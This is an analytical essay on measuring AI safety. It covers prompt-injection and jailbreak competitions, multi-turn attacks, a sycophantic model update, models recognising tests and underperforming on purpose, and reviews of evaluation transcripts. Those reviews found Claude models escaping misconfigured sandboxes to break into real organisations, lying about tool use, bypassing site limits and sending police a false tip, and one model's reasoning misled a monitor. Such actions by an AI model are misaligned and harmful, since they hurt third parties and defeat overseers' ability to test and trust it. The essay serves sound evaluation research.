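A few government specialists can try only a limited number of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack 13 leading models. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, in 41 scenarios, 37 of which counted towards the results. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not single out a particular company, which mattered because some of the companies whose models were tested also helped to sponsor and design the competition.

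To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and beat every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. The success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because of the concealment rule. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice the rate of successful attacks against it.

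These figures are much lower than CAISI's 81%, but the two aren't directly comparable. CAISI measured the success rate of one finished attack, whereas the competition's rates include every failed attempt made while developing a working attack. When the organisers re-ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the success rates were far higher for most models and exceeded 50% for the two weakest, but only 2.5% of the sample worked on Opus.

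The re-run also included Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition. The attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That may be a real improvement, but the comparison favours the newer model, because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

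Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. That is reasonable as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in practice, but it doesn't limit what a determined attacker could achieve. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas, and they couldn't adapt an attack mid-conversation. However, the organisers switched off most models' reasoning modes, which may have made some models easier to fool.

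CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends red-teaming competitions especially for models that have become robust to known, static attacks. Gray Swan intends to repeat its competition with new scenarios and models to keep the benchmark current.

### Anthropic's classifiers, tested twice

Anthropic has run two large adaptive tests of its constitutional classifiers, separate models that screen what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first test, in which invited participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get Claude to answer every question in a forbidden set. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public.

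| | Invited test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| System | A prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run | A revised version with far fewer needless refusals |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Target | Ten forbidden questions | Eight levels, each with a forbidden question |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

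The safeguard that broke was a different version from the one that had held. Anthropic had loosened the classifiers in between, because a filter that blocks ordinary customers has little commercial use, and the looser version may have been easier to beat. The number of questions, the participants and the time available also changed.

The difference between the two results might be due to chance. If universal jailbreaks against both versions turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours of effort, 3,000 hours of testing would find none about 44% of the time (e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 0.44). The public test hardly contradicts the invited test's evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find. The invited test could not have shown that none existed.

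The revised version had also done well on an automated test of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. Only 4.4% got through, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. But this test did not show that a member of the public could find a universal jailbreak within a week.

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic later replaced the system's separate input and output filters with a classifier that judges each output together with the conversation that led to it. This roughly halved the rate at which testers discovered high-risk vulnerabilities. A discovery rate is a better measure than a pass or fail result because it shows how much effort a break took, although it still depends on who does the testing.

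### One prompt or a whole conversation

Tests, like filters, need to judge a reply in its context. Many refusal tests send the model one harmful request and record whether it declines. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns against relying on these tests, because people usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Each message may look innocent on its own. Anthropic's example, according to Business Standard, is a conversation about a romance scam in which only the questions taken together reveal that the user means to exploit lonely people.

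Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so that the conversation can take a different course each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, so the result depends on the length of the conversation. A model with a 2% chance of a bad reply at each turn would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations, even if the user never escalated. A re-test therefore has to use the same number of turns as the original or report failures turn by turn.

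The company also objects to using refusal rates as a measure. A model that declined every question about suicide would score perfectly on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without support. A good answer about biology or hacking often helps with the legitimate part of the request and withholds the operational details. A higher refusal rate in a re-test can therefore mean the model has become less useful without becoming safer.

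Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with a single prompt and 73% over several turns. The success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. The highest rate, 88%, was for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and turning reasoning on roughly halved it.

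Yet Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of any model, about 8%, despite a fairly poor single-prompt result. Longer conversations alone are unlikely to make a model safer, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in other ways, which may also explain part of the gap for the other models. Cisco took both sets from a fixed snapshot of its own collection, with an average of only about 97 conversations per model, so small differences between models mean little. Still, more than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between their single-prompt and multi-turn rates, in one direction or the other, which is good reason to doubt any ranking based on single prompts.

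### Does a breakable safeguard still help?

Defenders can reply that every safeguard can be broken, and that one does its job if it makes an attack too slow or expensive to be worthwhile. An attack success rate of 90% doesn't measure how much effort the attack took. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study how hard any particular defence is to break. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, as is usual in security research, and they don't consider a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary chips a serious obstacle. That requirement might still deter an attacker with few resources, such as a teenager, though it would not deter a state agency.

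The competition offers some support for the defenders. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, or about once in 200 attempts, compared with about once in 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference is considerable for an attacker who has to do everything alone.

Most attackers don't have to, however, since they can copy what others have found. Let D be the cost of discovering an attack and N the number of successful uses that people make of it. On average, each successful use then costs its share of the discovery plus Irregular's cost per success, c/p (the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate):

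D/N + c/p.

Suppose discovering an attack takes $20,000 worth of expert time, each attempt costs $1 and half the attempts succeed. If the attack succeeds only once, that success costs $20,002 on average. If it succeeds a thousand times, the average cost per success falls to $22. A high discovery cost therefore gives lasting protection only if the attack stays secret, fails on other targets or stops working once the developer fixes the vulnerability. The competition gives little reason to expect attacks to fail on other targets, because one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

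A re-test could measure both the effort needed to find an attack and the effort needed to reuse it. For the first, the organisers would give several independent teams the same access and the same number of hours, and record how long each takes to find its first working attack. Suppose ten teams have 200 hours each, and three succeed, after 40, 90 and 150 hours. The average for those three is 93 hours, but this leaves out the seven teams that ran out of time, whose results are censored like an agent's unfinished runs. All ten teams together spent 1,680 hours on three discoveries, which gives an estimate of 560 hours per discovery if the chance of success per hour is roughly constant. The organisers would then repeat the exercise with the safeguard switched off, because the safeguard's contribution is the difference between the two figures. They would also need to test novices and experts separately.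 To measure reuse, they could give a working attack to people who didn't help find it and record how often it works for them.

Such a re-test should include whatever the company does to catch attackers, because a safeguard that occasionally lets an attack through can still be strong if failed attempts get people banned. If an attack works 1% of the time and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account blocked, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account. If the attack works 10% of the time, the chance is 69%.

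Anthropic now uses Claude for part of this monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model briefly assesses the safety of each conversation just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A flag also does not automatically lead to a ban, and a banned attacker may be able to open another account. A re-test of the whole system would therefore let the teams adapt to the monitoring as well as the filters, and would count the accounts they lost as well as the hours they spent.

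## Does behaviour in tests match behaviour in use?

Capability testers look for the best a model can do. Behaviour is a matter of frequency: how often does the model flatter, deceive or exceed its instructions in the situations it meets? Suppose p(s) is the share of real use that consists of situation s, and b(s) is the chance that the model misbehaves in that situation. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is then

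r = Σ p(s) × b(s),

summed over all situations. Testers can measure b(s) perfectly and still get r badly wrong if their prompts don't resemble real use.

Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations and 10% of difficult ones, while model B misbehaves in 0.1% of ordinary conversations and 40% of difficult ones. On a test made up only of difficult prompts, B looks four times worse. But if one real conversation in a thousand is difficult, A misbehaves in about 1% of all conversations and B in about 0.14%, so B is about seven times better in practice. The 40% figure doesn't estimate how B usually behaves, but it may be the more important figure if the difficult prompts come from people planning an attack.

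Better elicitation doesn't solve this problem. A sound capability score is always a minimum, but a behaviour score can be too high or too low, depending on which situations the testers chose.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks before release did not stop the update.

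Results from the automated tests, which covered personality and skills such as maths and coding, generally looked good. So did results from the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

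OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so a model trained partly to earn approval would tend to do well on it, whether by being useful or by flattering people.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.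 It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Real use in this case revealed a behaviour that nobody had tried to measure. None of the test scores turned out to be wrong, and rerunning the same tests would probably have produced the same good results.

### What another company's testers found

Outside testers may think of situations that a developer has overlooked. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house behaviour tests on each other's released models, and published the results that August. Both companies relaxed some external filters on their models, so the results describe the models more than the products built on them.

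Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report Anthropic's side of the exercise. A Claude model played the user in thousands of long conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and another scored the replies. OpenAI's o3 often did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged it, and a simple, direct request was often enough to get their help. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments to a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatility.

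Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the worst cases, models encouraged simulated users who seemed to be delusional. These models usually began by doubting the user and suggesting professional help, then shifted to encouragement over several turns, so a test of only the first reply would have missed the problem.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following system prompts when users tried to talk them out of it, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. In tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning mode on than off.

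Neither company treated these results as rates of misbehaviour in real use. Anthropic's scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. The ranking of models also changed when Bowman and colleagues used a second automated tester that tried many short exchanges instead of long conversations, and o3 no longer did better than the Claude 4 models. OpenAI built some of its conversations by finding weaknesses in its own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude, which may have different weaknesses.

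The scaffold, the software around the models, also caused problems. Anthropic had built it for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues think this had little effect on the misuse and sycophancy results, but it complicated the tests of deception and self-preservation, for which they published no scores.

The exercise is therefore better evidence that certain behaviours exist than of how common they are. It did not show that the companies' own testing had been badly wrong. OpenAI said it had internally found similar strengths in its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on.

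### How the question format and the scaffold change a safety score

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much such set-up details matter. He gave six leading models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

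Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. One was a loop in which the model could reason and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The loop may have had little chance to change anything, because it called the model again only after a tool call, and the model made one in only about a quarter of the recorded runs.

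The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate "worker" call, and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. The workers therefore answered an open question, and a final call had to turn their replies into one of the original choices.

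This suggested that the format might matter more than the scaffold, so Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised scores by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 9.2 points, while scores on a set of factual questions about AI did not change significantly. Format also affected how models ranked on sycophancy, with GPT-5.2 doing best on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 on open ones. When the format stayed the same, a gentler scaffold that showed every worker the whole question changed almost nothing. Models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 with and without it on multiple-choice questions, and 837 against 843 on open ones.

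Software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps between formats to the whole procedure and does not claim that models become safer without answer options. If he had changed only the grading, detecting refusals by keyword search instead of with an AI judge, he would have invented, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

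The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't tell from the average whether a scaffold will make its own model look safer or less safe. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, which may have favoured that model, and he asks for an independent replication. His scaffolds were also simpler than commercial ones, and none of his benchmarks tested catastrophic behaviour.

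A changed safety score is weak evidence that a system's behaviour has changed if the re-testers also changed the answer format or the grader. Re-testers need results from the configuration that people use.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has tried to avoid invented prompts altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use conversations that people have already had with an older model to forecast how a new one will behave. The method, published in 2026, has five steps:

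1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the older model, Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete what followed.
2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. This rate, written r(X → Y), is the forecast.
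5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X, and compare the actual rate, r(X), with the forecast.

The sampled situations come from real users, so the sample reflects p(s), the mix of situations. The forecast can still be wrong if people use the new model differently or if the replay differs from the real product.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to track 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content, encouraging delusions, inventing facts and lying about tools. They made the comparison in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but for GPT-5.4 they froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results.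 The main GPT-5.4 forecasts were therefore not final when OpenAI released the model.

The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly more often than OpenAI's usual test, which reuses difficult prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation was right in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were in one category, extremism, where its prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without that category, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7. Nobody can know before a release which behaviours will change by that much. Over all 27 comparisons, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the usual test 16 times.

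The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer to the observed rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. In many categories GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor, and there the simulation mostly added error. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least 1.5 times.

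The following rates, per 100,000 replies, include some of its best and worst forecasts.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were now exactly right, any remaining error had to come from the replay environment, and most of the largest errors came from there. With a perfect replay environment,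 the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects a mismatch between its test software and the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT across these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated search would have found it before release if the method had existed then, but finding one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the search would find others.

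The method's design limits what it can detect. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a sample of one million. The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so if they overlook a kind of deception, both figures could be too low and still match. The candidate writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method might miss a gradual decline like the one Bowman and colleagues saw with delusional users. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were estimating average rates, which can hide lapses at critical moments. For example, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scripted emotional conversations and found that GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, but scored 3.6 in the early turns of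 one conversation in which a child disclosed self-harm.

The forecasts cover ordinary ChatGPT use and exclude business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a second model generated plausible tool responses in place of live calls. Once this second model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, another model could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

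Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues were right about 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave more. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

### When a model recognises the test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that the company's models have recognised tests and changed their behaviour in some scenarios, and that they may recognise tests more often than researchers believe.

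Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways. They can show a transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test. They can search the reasoning the model wrote while it worked for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. They can also search that reasoning more broadly for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the model's work. Williams and colleagues used all three measures on GPT-5.2.

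| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its behaviour | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The three measures can give very different results for the same test. In one of the scheming tests, which involved questions about scientific literature, the fresh copy recognised almost every transcript as a test, yet the model never mentioned being tested in its own reasoning. The fresh copy relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and being asked may have prompted it to look for them. Counting mentions in the written reasoning can instead miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Changes in wording can also affect the count. According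 to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more requests and phrased its refusals differently.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a safety result only if it affects what the model does. Automated monitors judged that metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions far more in the scheming and cheating tests than in real use. This is some evidence that metagaming distorted the test results, provided the model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it made its decisions.

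A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can provide evidence of whether it distinguishes tests from deployment, without relying on what it writes. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B. They averaged the model's activations on examples about testing and on examples about deployment, then subtracted the deployment average from the testing average. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and the further a new prompt's activations lie along it, the more test-like the prompt is to the model. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the chosen probe ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 52% for a random direction and 58% for a comparison of prompt lengths.

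The probe classified between 37% and 100% of prompts as tests across four sets designed to test deception, depending on the set. The lowest figure came from short prompts that resembled real situations. But the probe may partly detect style. It also classified real users' maths questions as tests when they looked like benchmark problems, and text it classified as a test often had more formatting.

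### Suppressing the recognition

Testers can respond by making their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has added measures for this to Petri, its automated auditing tool, and according to Kumari it now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. Testers can instead keep the scenario unchanged and use steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while it runs, to interfere with its recognition of the test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on knowing it was being tested.

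Nguyen and colleagues tried steering on a model that was underperforming because they had prompted it to. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, Llama normally got 58.6% right, and the prompt cut this to 15.6%. They measured how much of the lost 43 points each intervention restored:

recovery = (steered score − 15.6) ÷ (58.6 − 15.6).

Steering with their own probes recovered less than 5%. They also tried directions that other researchers had extracted from the model and labelled by topic. The best of those related to testing or deception recovered about 25%, or 11 points, but one labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. The gain from the relevant directions therefore can't confidently be attributed to a change in what the model recognised. Steering may have produced some of it by disrupting the model's ability to follow its instruction to underperform. Adding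 a sentence to the prompt to suggest that the model was in deployment recovered 83%, far more than any steering.

Steering can distort behaviour for other reasons. A direction that separates tests from ordinary use may also represent formality, caution or the expectation of an exam question, and removing it would weaken these too. If a model becomes more reckless after steering, it might have been hiding its recklessness, or the steering might have removed some of its ordinary caution. Strong steering can also make a model less competent, which could look like better behaviour if the harmful act takes skill.

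Controls can narrow down the explanation. Researchers can steer the model equally strongly along unrelated directions, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and count only the difference in effect. They can check that the steered model still performs normally on harmless tasks. They could also steer the model during replayed real conversations, where it almost never recognises a test. If its behaviour changes there too, the steering has an effect other than removing that recognition.

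Anthropic points out that an alarming transcript from an audit bears on the risk in use only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and the model would act the same way outside the audit. Even a clean result from suppression would address only the second condition, because the first depends on p(s), which no change to the model's activations can reveal. Anthropic therefore intends to keep some of its safety arguments independent of realistic tests, for example by monitoring its models after release, when the situations and the behaviour are real.

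## What turns up when old evaluation records are checked again?

A large developer has far more evaluation transcripts than its staff can read, so a serious event can go unnoticed for months. Researchers can still search the transcripts or regrade the old runs after the developer withdraws the model.

### Anthropic's first search

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether anything similar had happened unnoticed in its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review of 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, across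 six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

In each run, the model had to find secret information hidden on a simulated network. According to the prompt, it had no internet access. But the test environments, built by Irregular, had been misconfigured and were connected to the internet, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either, so without the transcripts the incidents might never have been discovered.

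Anthropic could have found them sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss a rare event. If reviewers had looked at a random 5% of the runs (an invented figure), they would have had about a 26% chance of seeing at least one of the six (1 − 0.95⁶).

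The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to look for the relevant material (an "agentic search") so that it could disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's systems. The earliest incidents reported in July were from April.

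The first search missed the January transcript because it was not among the 141,006 selected for review, so more careful reading would not have uncovered it.

### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, as well as transcripts from many evaluations unrelated to hacking, from training environments, and from helper agents started by other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

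This method removed the weakness in July, which was the need to know in advance which environments were online. But its first stage discarded 98% of the transcripts without checking what the model had done in them, so Claude did not review any incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access in the transcript.

Claude can also misjudge what it reads. Anthropic tested this with a different tool, a monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. On the transcript of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another of the incidents, however, Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have detected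 nothing if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm it was causing. Reviewers could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate anything flagged in either run.

The scan found all four known incidents, but that is a small test. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. They were far from a random sample, since they all came from one company's environments and Anthropic knew about them before it designed the scan.

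Less serious incidents continued to emerge. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around access restrictions. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged it as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and the police department says Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of the large scan. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

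ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the review began with hacking evaluations in which internet access was supposed to be off, and only later expanded to tests that use live websites. Transcripts of live-website tests normally contain web addresses, so reviewers have to judge what the model did on each site. This is much harder to automate than looking for a connection that should not exist.

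A search also depends on which records were kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous biology requests from outside contractors. The setting also stopped the filters from logging what they flagged, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and run Claude Sonnet 5 over the contractors' messages. This would have been impossible if the transcripts had been deleted.

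The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few organisations could afford a search on Anthropic's scale. METR has done an initial scan of its own evaluations and says it has no evidence that any agent hacked a third party during them (METR, 2026). How reassuring that is depends on how likely the scan was to find such a case.

### Why three incidents in 141,006 runs are not a rate

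Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in about 47,000. Six runs were affected, or one in about 23,500. Neither figure estimates how often Claude would break into a real system if it had the chance.

Many of the 141,006 runs may have given the model no chance to reach outside systems. Anthropic selected runs in which it thought Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and it is unclear how many had a working connection. Even with a connection, a model that quickly finds the secret information has no reason to look elsewhere. In at least three of the four incidents, including the one from January, the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach or break into its intended target. The model also worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each affected run, which gave it more opportunity than a short run would have.

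The search may also have missed some affected runs among those it covered. Let F be the number of affected runs found, s the search's sensitivity (the share of affected runs it detects), and M the number of runs with a real opportunity. If every reported case is genuine, the rate is roughly

F ÷ (s × M).

As an invented example, suppose the search detects 60% of affected runs, and only 2,000 runs had both a working connection and a reason for the model to use it. The six runs it found would then imply about ten in total, or about 0.5% of those 2,000. Changing either assumption could change that rate considerably.

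| Assumptions | Estimated affected runs | Runs with an opportunity | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run counts, nothing missed | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| Every run counts, 60% detected | 10 | 141,006 | 0.007% |
| 2,000 runs count, 60% detected | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The last rate is more than 100 times the first. Correcting for missed cases changes the rate much less here than correcting for opportunity does, but the reverse could be true if a search found only one case in a thousand.

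The six runs were also not independent, because four of them repeated one evaluation whose fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. If Anthropic had run that evaluation ten times as often, the count might have been much higher with no change in the model. All the models also ran without the released products' cyber safeguards and were instructed to attack something, so even a correct rate for these tests would not apply to ordinary use.

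Reviewers could measure a search's sensitivity by planting transcripts that contain invented incidents. If the search finds 30 of 50 planted transcripts, its sensitivity is about 60%, give or take 14 points. But real cases may be harder to find than planted ones, as with abilities deliberately hidden in a model.

They could also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two searches, as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ incidents and m are common to both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Anthropic's July search found three incidents and its large scan found four, including the same three, so the estimate is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none remain undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent. Anthropic knew what the first had found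 when it designed the second, and both relied on AI to read the transcripts, so both may well have missed the same incidents.

### Changing the explanation of a known incident

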